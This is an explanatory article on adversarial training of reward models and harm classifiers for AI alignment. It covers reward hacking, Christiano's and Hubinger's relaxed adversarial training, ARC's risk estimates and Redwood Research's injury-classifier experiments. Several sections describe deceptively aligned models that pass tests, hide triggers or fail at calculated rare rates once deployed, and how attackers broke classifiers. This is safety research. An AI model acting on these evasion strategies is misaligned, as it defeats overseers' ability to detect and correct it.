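# Adversarial Training of Reward Models and Harm Classifiers as an Alignment Strategy

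## Learned evaluators, their errors and adversarial training

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores or classifies the behaviour of another system. Developers train one when they want to judge every answer an AI system gives but have no formula for doing so and too few people to do it by hand. Evaluators make mistakes, including on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Adversarial training is a way of removing such mistakes. People or programs search for inputs that the model misjudges, developers retrain it on those inputs with the right labels, and the search starts again on the new version. The method developed around image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, have since applied it to evaluators.

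### Three uses of an evaluator

A reward model supplies the training signal for another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it as a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. These scores are usually converted into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer *a*, with score $r_a$, to answer *b*, with score $r_b$, with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce answers that score higher. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, but it also covers a model whose outputs an evaluator only filters.

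A harm classifier flags harmful inputs or outputs so that a deployed system can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system in which one classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as it appears. After each word fragment, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate gets too high. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a simpler system. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, a classifier estimated whether anyone was injured in it, and the system drew new sentences until one passed.

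The third use is as a judge, whose verdict a person or program relies on. A Go program chooses its moves using a network that estimates from a board position who is likely to win. A language-model judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used such a judge to compare chatbots, and gave it each pair of answers in both orders because the order can sway the verdict. Judges' errors can also be exploited. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their classifiers and had a language model grade how much harmful detail each attack extracted. Many of the highest-scoring entries had exploited the grader, partly with very long answers that earned points through volume, and were less successful against the classifiers than their grades suggested.

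### The threshold and the two error rates

A classifier outputs a score, such as an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that a text is harmful, and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. A classifier that flags everything has no false negatives, but it is useless because it also flags every harmless text.

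A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from misses. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Although the study compared different models rather than one model at different thresholds, fewer false alarms tended to come with more misses across the whole set of models.

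Many developers set the threshold at 0.5, which is often a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on South-East Asian languages, two fine-tuned classifiers did best with a threshold near 0.1. Operators of large services tend to consider false positives first, since harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic. In a phishing-filter example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends 750. Sharma and colleagues accordingly began by capping the added refusals on a collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations at half a percentage point. They then tried many threshold settings and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) within that cap.

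A classifier that looks good on average can do poorly under a strict limit on false positives. One guard model examined in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are exactly zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When held to a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

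How many false positives are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. Ziegler and colleagues had their system reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury. Their final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious test items and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly hurt the stories, because the system could always generate another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of its harmless requests would lose its users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the benefit of a strict threshold with fewer wrongful refusals. A first classifier that takes little compute flags about a tenth of all traffic, and a stronger one re-examines that tenth and alone decides what to refuse.

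### Why rare errors matter under optimization

Both error rates are averages over some collection of inputs. They say little about what happens when a procedure goes looking for the errors. Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly except that it gives one in 10,000 a top score that the answer does not deserve. The chance of meeting at least one such answer among *n* is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n .$$

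If a reward model wrongly gives its highest score to one answer in 10,000, a tester who draws 100 answers has about a 1% chance of finding such an error. A developer may use the same model for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* = 10,000, the chance that a misjudged answer appears is about 63%, and the procedure keeps it because of its high score. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-*n* up to 60,000, where the chance would exceed 99.7%. The error rate is the same in the test and the selection. Reinforcement learning can make matters worse because each update makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so an answer that was one in 10,000 at the start may become the policy's usual output. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that an answer gets a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure, whether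 or not the policy intends it.

To measure the effect without paying people for endless comparisons, Gao and colleagues appointed one large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against the small models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed the curve

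$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from what the original policy would write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. True quality therefore peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and declines from there. Ordinary noise in the scores cannot account for the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent and well-behaved, harder optimization would waste some effort on noise but would still improve the answers. Something nastier must be at work, and very large errors at the far end of the scale are one candidate. Nobody can check for them exhaustively: *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a study of that possibility, puts the number of token sequences one would have to search at more than $10^{2000}$.

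More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, further optimization brings no benefit and risks harm. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3 units, which for best-of-*n* corresponds to sampling about ten times as many answers. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted curve closely. The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare in advance, without knowing which answers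 are good. Adversarial training does not meet that assumption, since each new round of examples comes from the current model's errors.

### The min-max formula

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a broad definition of an adversarial example: an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The best-known cases are photographs in which someone has altered the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier names a different object. For this setting Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

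$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary data. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed small amount.

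The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to an image that raises the model's loss the most. Mądry and colleagues do this in small steps. They nudge each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it has left, and repeat. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images. If the final value is close to zero, no change within $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model on typical data.

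That guarantee covers only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and in practice nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points and kept reaching similar losses, but they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Adversarial training made image classifiers harder to fool but did not make them secure.

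### Restricted and unrestricted inputs

The formula keeps the label $y$ fixed after the attack. This is safe for small changes to a photograph, because a cat with a few altered pixels is still a cat. In text, a small change can alter the correct label. For example, adding the word "not" can turn a harmless instruction into a dangerous one. Gilmer and colleagues rank attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways no person would notice. The next may make any change that preserves the content, as when someone crops a pirated broadcast to get past a copyright filter. Less restricted attackers may choose any input that looks genuine, or any input that carries some required content. The least restricted attacker may choose any input at all.

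Someone attacking a harm classifier sits near the loose end, held back only by the need for the answer to contain the harmful information in usable form. A policy in training is freer still, since it can write anything and has no human observer to deceive. For inputs like these the formula becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}L(\theta,x',y^*(x')),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all texts the attacker could submit and $y^*(x')$ is the correct label of whichever text the attacker settles on. The average over ordinary data has gone, because the attacker no longer starts from a given example. The correct label is now a function, and somebody has to supply its values.

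*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle. Attackers could submit any image, so no stored label existed, and an attack counted only if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously on what the picture showed. A model could abstain, but one confident mistake was enough to break it. Tamber and colleagues avoid the need for a human panel when testing reward models. They start with a pair of answers in which people have already preferred one, then make small edits to the rejected answer. If the edited version outscores the preferred one, the reward model has failed, because changing a few characters or words rarely turns a worse answer into a better one. This method works for small edits, but a newly written answer still needs a judge.

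### The loop

For text, the procedure has four steps, all of which Redwood's story filter illustrates. In the first step, the attack, Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write story continuations in which a character plainly gets hurt but which the classifier scored below 0.05. They used this threshold instead of the finished system's stricter 0.002 because it yielded more examples, though those examples might resemble the finished system's real failures less closely.

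Other people need to check the attackers' submissions before they are used for retraining, because an attacker who believes he has found an error may have written something ambiguous. When contractors began working with software that suggested word changes, other people judged only about 40% of their submissions to be clear injuries, 30% to be harmless and 30% uncertain. Without this check, retraining would teach the classifier the attackers' misjudgements. The harmless submissions were also added to the training data, labelled as harmless.

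Then the developers retrain on a mix of the new examples and the original data, so that the classifier keeps its performance on ordinary stories. Finally, they must attack the retrained version, because, as Gilmer and colleagues explain, any attack procedure that ignores the current model produces a fixed kind of input that a defender can learn to recognize from samples. An attack that responds to each repair, which security researchers call an adaptive attack, is harder to defend against. Tamber and colleagues point out that the policy acts as an adaptive attacker on a reward model without anyone arranging it, because every training step moves the policy towards whatever the reward model currently scores too highly.

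The adversarial training loop has no natural stopping point. When attackers stop finding errors, the model may have few left, or the attackers may have run out of ideas.

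## Why alignment researchers proposed adversarial training

Alignment researchers first made the case for adversarial training of AI systems that act, and only later for the models that judge them. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the original case in essays published in 2018 and 2019. He argued that a very capable system might do irreversible damage quickly, so developers need some assurance that it will never fail too badly on a rare or unfamiliar input, as well as good average performance on the training data. He thought the difficulty of getting that assurance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI with present-day machine learning might prove impossible. He hoped adversarial training could help, along with mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour and tools for inspecting its internal workings.

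### Average performance and the single catastrophe

Ordinary training corrects the mistakes that appear during training. That is enough when no single action can do great harm, because developers can correct each mistake after it happens. In Redwood's 2022 work, Ziegler and colleagues called this the low-stakes regime and contrasted it with a high-stakes regime, in which one action can be catastrophic and worst-case performance matters more than average performance.

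In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview with the podcast host Filan, Ziegler credited Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The first, on this account, is oversight: finding a training signal that reliably tells good actions from bad ones. The second remains even if the signal is perfect, because producing it may mean running an AI system many times or consulting many people, which costs too much to do for every action after release. A filter can't always replace that supervision. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, points out that blocking an action may itself be catastrophic when no safe alternative exists. The system therefore has to behave well every time without supervision.

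This still allows a system to make mistakes. Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly when it meets something new, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought ruling out benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Rohin Shah similarly argued in his *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* that people make mistakes too, and that what matters is that an AI system always tries to do what its users want. Shah thought "corrigible" behaviour, which keeps people in control, was especially easy to check for because it seems not to depend on the domain the system works in.

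Christiano acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure can blur. If a system has a slightly wrong model of someone's preferences and searches hard for whatever that model rates highest, the benign error ends up working against that person. Gao and colleagues' small reward models failed in much this way when policies optimized against them. Researchers therefore cannot ignore benign errors in an evaluator that a policy optimizes against.

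Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, wrote *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). ("Inner alignment" concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on.) He expects any safe system to include a penalty for unacceptable behaviour in its training objective, but argues that the penalty alone gives only an average-case guarantee, and only while conditions of use resemble those of training. A model that plans may also have learned an objective that merely coincided with the intended one during training, so its skills could carry over to new situations while its good behaviour did not. Hubinger's worst case is a "deceptively aligned" model, which behaves well in training so that training will not change it, and intends to do something else later.

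### What the adversary cannot find

Christiano proposed adversarial training in which a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that lead to catastrophe. Redwood Research later tried the plain version of this on its story filter, a project Christiano had suggested.

A search for failures during training can miss some however long it lasts. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the *N*th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. In that case, searching ten times as long uncovers only three or four more failures, and the rest will keep appearing in the real world, which is far more varied than any training procedure. ARC adds that the people looking for failures after release may spend more on the search than the developers did.

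An adversary that understands a model completely may still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has yet found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. An adversary could find this rule in the model but could not write the input that triggers it, because no known method can factor the number in a practical time. The model could still recognize the primes, since checking them takes one multiplication. If somebody publishes them years later, inputs that contain them will make the model misbehave.

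The example is contrived, but as Hubinger observes, the same gap exists wherever a condition is easier to check than to bring about. A model trained on web text will have some idea of the date and could behave differently after a certain year. The adversary can put a later date in a prompt, but it cannot supply real news from a future year. Hubinger also mentions conditions where nobody knows whether they can be met, so the adversary could not even prove there was a danger.

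### Relaxing the adversary's task

Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe a dangerous situation instead of constructing it. He called the description a pseudo-input. For the model above, it might be "a text that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then uses whatever tools exist for looking inside the model to judge what it would do with such a text. If the overseer judges that behavior unacceptable, training penalizes the model as if the text had existed, and the adversary looks for another description.

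Some descriptions have to be ruled out. Christiano wanted it to be easy for the adversary to find a damning description whenever one exists, and reasonably easy for a good model to have none. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" fails the second requirement because it assumes the misbehaviour it is supposed to reveal, so no model could pass. A description like "an input that contains X" meets that requirement.

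Hubinger replaced this restriction with a weighting. He treats a description $\alpha$ as a condition that an input may or may not satisfy, and approximates the risk in deployment by

$$P(\text{bad})\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha),$$

where "bad" means that the model behaves unacceptably on an input drawn from actual use. The first factor on the right is the chance that such an input satisfies the description, and the second is the chance of bad behaviour if it does. Suppose the overseer expects one input in a million to contain the factors, and is 90% sure that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is based on a risk of about nine in ten million per input. A description of something that will never happen now costs the model almost nothing, so nobody has to ban it.

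If the probabilities are right, the product cannot overstate the risk, since it counts only the bad inputs that fit one description. But the adversary can offer the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The second factor is then one, and the overseer must estimate the first, the probability that such an input occurs, which is the original question. Hubinger acknowledges that the difficulty remains, either in the adversary's descriptions or in the overseer's estimates.

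Another relaxation on Christiano's list lets the adversary alter some of the model's internal computation. Instead of finding the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary could activate the model's internal signal for having received them as input and watch what the model does. The adversary must be able to produce any internal state that a real input could cause, but with too much freedom it could make any model misbehave. For instance, an honest model that can predict a hostile opponent's moves presumably has parts that a crude intervention would turn into hostile behaviour. A dishonest model, meanwhile, might compute its trigger in such a tangled way that no small change sets it off.

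Instead of searching for failures, ARC's version estimates their probability. It treats the people or programs hunting for failures as a random process and tries to work out how likely that process is to hit a catastrophe, even if it never has. For example, a detector might flag an output only when it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. If inspection shows that each direction depends on a feature that is active 1% of the time, and the features are independent, the probability of a flag is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$, too low for any feasible amount of sampling to find a case. One of ARC's methods approximates the activity in each layer of a network by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates how the distribution changes from one layer to the next. The adversary can then choose the starting distribution that gives the highest estimate of catastrophe,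 and training lowers that estimate.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. ARC gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and reports whether the two answers agree, which they always do. An estimator that goes layer by layer and cannot follow the function treats the two answers as independent and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed and presents it as an illustration of the problem. The methods in its experiments had also not yet beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that deliberately samples more of the inputs likely to cause failure and corrects for the oversampling.

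### Whether the overseer would recognize a failure

Every version needs a way to tell a catastrophe from an ordinary action, which in practice would be another learned evaluator. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that its developers trust. They would give it more time than the stronger system had, let it question the stronger system about each part of a proposed action and run its own experiments, and have it flag anything it did not understand. ARC says this could fail if the stronger system can identify catastrophic actions that the weaker one has no chance of detecting. It could also fail if harmless actions set off the detector by accident, as altered photographs do with image classifiers, so often that they hide the rare alarms caused by a dangerous model. The estimates still separate a dangerous model from a safe one as long as the detector has some chance, even a small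 one, of catching each catastrophe.

Christiano responded to the general worry by proposing to make the overseer smarter than the model it oversees. He hoped to do this through "amplification", in which, roughly, a person works with the help of AI systems and so judges better than either could alone. He suspected that much of the field's pessimism about reliability came from picturing a model smarter than its overseer.

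Amplification is circular, however, because the overseer relies on help from the model it is checking. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He suggests keeping people involved, at least early on, and having an older, trusted version of the model check the newer one often enough that the newer one never gets far enough ahead to deceive it. When a check finds a fault, the overseer searches the saved versions for the point where the fault appeared, and training restarts from just before that point.

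The overseer does have one advantage, which is that it can start by assuming that a model it does not understand may be dangerous. The adversary then needs only a moderately plausible story of failure, and the overseer rejects the model unless convinced that it is safe. But this rule also makes Hubinger's last condition the hardest to meet. Developers must be able to find a model that is useful, safe, and transparent enough to convince the overseer of its safety with high confidence. Hubinger writes that the approach has little chance of working if no method can make capable models that transparent.

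### Models that can tell a test from the real thing

Even a capable overseer may be fooled by a model that only behaves safely while it is being tested. Training that punishes every failure the adversary finds rewards a model equally for becoming safe and for getting better at noticing when an adversary wrote the input. Ziegler wrote that a deceptive model could wait for some unmistakable sign that it had been released, or it could fail at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss the failures but some would probably occur over a much longer period of use.

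The random strategy allows a calculation. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in $n$ independent trials and will then face $m$ uses of exactly the same kind. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

With as many trials as uses, the chance of a failure in use is about one half. Reducing it to 1% takes roughly 100 trials for every use, and a popular system may handle more requests in a day than its testers can try in months. The chance is almost the same for a model that fails on purpose. If it picks the failure rate that maximizes its chance of passing all $n$ trials and then failing at least once in $m$ uses, its chance of failing in use is $m/(m+n)$. The odds are much better if it would take several failures, rather than one, to cause a disaster.

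All this assumes that the model cannot tell trials from real use. Hubinger suggests enforcing the assumption where possible, for example by using a model only in situations it could not distinguish from training. Christiano hoped that inspection would help where the assumption can't be enforced. He reasoned that a malign failure takes competence, and that training produces competence only in parts of the model that are active on the training data. The mechanisms behind such a failure should therefore already be running during training, where people can study them, even if the conditions that would cause the failure never occur there.

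However, he was wary of training against the failures that inspection finds, because many rounds of this could leave only failures that people can't understand. If inspection ever exposed a potential catastrophe in a project whose methods were at all shaky, he advised treating it as a near miss and seriously reworking the project.

ARC's reply relies on a deceptive model making mistakes. Even a model that is very good at recognizing tests will sometimes mistake a test for real use, and since catastrophic actions are complicated, a safe model would hardly ever take one by accident. A deceptive model should therefore have a much higher estimated rate of catastrophe than a safe one, though both rates may be tiny. The estimate can be crude as long as it shows the difference. The method fails if the model would act only on one particular input that it can predict and the testers don't know about,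 such as the solution to a puzzle it expects someone to solve. ARC hopes to close this gap by including the model's knowledge of future inputs in the estimate, which is an unsolved problem.

Filan also suggested to Ziegler that a model might steer events towards a situation no tester had covered, and only then misbehave. Ziegler answered that such steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which oversight should catch. Defining it as unacceptable seems right, but it means the overseer has more to detect.

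### Where the proposal stands

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group's most recent account, gives one ARC researcher's own view and was written after ARC's October 2024 overview. The aim is still to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small, without needing an input that causes one. The plan now is to watch a model throughout its training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from its code that they couldn't learn by running it. If a model's weights could hide their workings in this way, examining them after training might be hopeless.

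ARC has made progress on the estimates themselves. For simple networks with random weights and random inputs, it has an algorithm that calculates the average output to a given accuracy with less computation than sampling would take. Trained networks are not random, so adapting the method to them means finding their structure and describing it in a form the estimator can use. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time lately on what the system should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the programme. He thinks another tool, meant to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but he cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

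## Redwood Research's injury classifier, 2021–2022

Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a deliberately small problem. A language model continued a piece of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject every sentence in which a character was injured. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, described the target as 99.999% reliability, where 95% or 99% is more usual.

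Ziegler and colleagues call the choice of injuries arbitrary. They wanted a task that people without special training could judge and a fairly small model could learn, so that they could push reliability further than machine-learning research usually does. They also wanted a task with no formal definition of failure, so that people would have to judge the results because no program or mathematical proof could check them.

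### High-stakes reliability

The preprint defines a high-stakes setting with three ingredients. A system $\pi$ receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$. A rule $c(x,y)$ marks certain outputs as catastrophes, which the system must avoid once it is in use. A score $r(x,y)$ measures how well the system does its ordinary job, and its average over typical inputs is

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

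Adversarial training should turn $\pi$ into a new system $\tilde\pi$ that causes far fewer catastrophes while $R$ stays nearly as high.

As in Christiano's account, developers can apply $c$ during training but not to every output afterwards. Otherwise they would use $c$ as the filter. Ziegler and colleagues have in mind labellers who can examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely but not hundreds of millions. Developers could also include catastrophes in $r$ as very large penalties. The team kept the two separate so that ordinary training could optimize $r$ while adversarial training focused on a yes-or-no question.

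Current techniques may not be able to prevent every catastrophe, and very low failure rates are hard to measure. The conference version by Ziegler and colleagues therefore measures how often the system fails on examples that people built to make it fail, and how hard it is to find a new failure with a particular style of attack. Both measures depend on who is attacking, which turned out to matter a great deal.

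### The generator and the filter

In the story task, $x$ is a three-sentence excerpt and $y$ is the next sentence. The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on fan fiction from a 300-gigabyte archive. Training covered only the beginning of the archive, which was in alphabetical order, so an unusual amount of the training text was about the teenage spy Alex Rider. The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters.

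Labellers read each excerpt with its continuation, a pair the team called a snippet. They marked the snippet injurious if, on the most natural reading, the last sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the excerpt had suggested. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut. Illness and death counted. Labellers could also answer "unsure", and the team treated those snippets as injurious in training to make the classifier cautious.

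Only about one in 40 random snippets is injurious, so the team searched the archive for more using handwritten rules, such as looking for "sliced" near a word for a weapon but not near a word for food. The resulting training set held 166,210 snippets, 10% of them injurious.

The finished system uses rejection sampling, drawing sentences from the generator until the classifier accepts one. After 100 failures it outputs nothing. Ziegler told Filan that the team did not train the generator to avoid injuries. Any injury in the output is therefore a sentence that the classifier wrongly accepted. The preprint mentions that developers who found repeated sampling too slow could train the generator against the classifier, which would make the classifier a reward model.

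### Three rounds of attack

A classifier trained only on the ordinary data was easy to break by hand. For the first round, the team built a web page where contractors could enter an excerpt and a continuation, see the classifier's score, and submit anything they considered injurious that scored below 0.05. The round yielded 1,492 training examples, 46% of which labellers judged injurious. Partway through, the team replaced the classifier under attack with one retrained on the examples collected so far, hoping to push the contractors towards new ideas.

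Contractors could write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, partly because restricting them to its likely outputs would have been technically awkward and slow. Ziegler and colleagues also expected that a powerful misaligned system could deliberately look for ways around a filter, so they wanted to find every weakness, including those that GPT-Neo's outputs would never expose.

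The second round used GPT-3 to paraphrase the hand-written examples, with the aim of changing names and details but keeping any implied injury. The team kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and continued until it had 5 to 10 for each original. This took little effort and produced the largest adversarial set, with 12,514 training examples, but labellers judged only 21% of them injurious. Keeping only accepted paraphrases must have favoured those in which the injury had disappeared.

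In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets until their scores fell below 0.05. A new tool highlighted the words to which the score was most sensitive. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the score. This round added 4,904 training examples, 62% of which were injurious.

In one such session, logged in the appendix, a contractor started with a snippet about someone expecting to search a building full of bodies, which scored 0.67. After 23 minutes of alternating between the tool's suggestions and hand edits, the contractor had lowered the score to 0.002. The edits introduced the phrase "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which is unusual for fan fiction.

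Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacker. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the two disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier had flagged a harmless sentence, not because one had missed an injury, and the language model kept producing similar snippets. The team also saw a problem in principle. If a language model could reliably identify descriptions of injuries better than the classifier, developers could use that ability to build a better classifier.

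### How the threshold came to be about 0.002

The team wanted the lowest threshold that would not noticeably spoil the stories. They measured quality by asking people to compare a filtered continuation with an unfiltered one. Ties counted as half a win, so 50% means filtering did no harm.

Repeating those comparisons for every possible threshold would have been slow, so the team reused one set of judgements. For each excerpt, they drew between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered continuations and asked contractors to pick the better one in each pair. For any threshold, they could then count how often contractors had preferred the continuations that would have passed. An excerpt with no passing continuation counted as a loss. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%, which was between 0.0017 and 0.0021 for the four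 classifiers in the final experiment.

At these thresholds the classifiers rejected about a quarter of random snippets, but 50–60% of the sentences proposed while the system was running. The rate was higher in use because a fight scene may need dozens of draws and a quiet conversation only one, so difficult excerpts made up a large share of the total. On average the system needed two to two and a half draws per accepted sentence.

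In a direct check on 5,000 excerpts, filtered text was preferred between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time across the four classifiers, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. For one classifier, the interval ended just below 50%, so filtering may have reduced quality slightly, though too little for a reader to notice. The system found no acceptable continuation for 3 to 13 of the 5,000 excerpts, depending on the classifier, with the most failures for the last one.

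Ziegler and colleagues think their system was reliable largely because strict classifier thresholds did little to reduce output quality in this task. They leave open whether such thresholds would work as well for open-ended generation.

### Results on ordinary stories

To separate the effects of the attacks, the team trained four classifiers, each with the data from one more round. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets at each step, so that every classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets before the team repeated injurious ones to balance the classes. The test set consisted of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 of them injurious. These are the conference figures:

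| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only (baseline) | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| + hand-written attacks | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training did not visibly change any of these numbers. Ordinary training and a strict threshold had already made the baseline very reliable.

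The share of injuries missed is not quite the failure rate of the finished system. The system keeps drawing until a sentence passes, so an excerpt whose continuations almost all fail still produces an output, although it seldom appears among the accepted test snippets. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\hat p(x)},$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the share of 100 fresh continuations of the same excerpt that the classifier accepted. A snippet from an excerpt with a 2% acceptance rate thus counts 50 times. By this estimate, filtering with the baseline reduced injurious sentences from about 2.4% of outputs to 0.003%, roughly an 800-fold reduction. The final classifier came out at 0.0022%, with an interval running from zero to 0.0056%, so the two are indistinguishable. The true error bars are probably wider still, because the sample could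 easily have missed a few failures with large weights.

Two or three misses are too few to rank the classifiers, but looser thresholds produce far more misses to compare. The team plotted the error rates at 20 thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1 and again found no meaningful difference between the classifiers. Replacing over a tenth of the ordinary training data with strange adversarial text had neither hurt nor helped performance on normal stories.

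The four classifiers missed only four distinct snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, a sentence that first mentions a character who has died. The final classifier caught that one but missed two others. One was a remark to a man that he "didn't look so good last time", which could refer to an injury or a hangover. The other, which all four classifiers missed, was a sentence about remembering a past life, which technically implies a death.

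### Results under attack

Adversarial training made the classifiers harder for people to break. In the main experiment, contractors used the rewriting tool to attack all four classifiers over 14 days. Each day the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one. The contractors now had to beat the real threshold of about 0.002, which the screen rescaled to the familiar 0.05. Two other people checked each successful rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. Contractors took longer to find a failure with each added round of training, and they took about twice as long to break the final classifier as the baseline.

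In a smaller experiment, Ziegler and colleagues timed attacks with and without the tool. With it, the average time per successful attack rose from 13 minutes on the baseline classifier to 26 on the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 44-minute average is the least certain of the four, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

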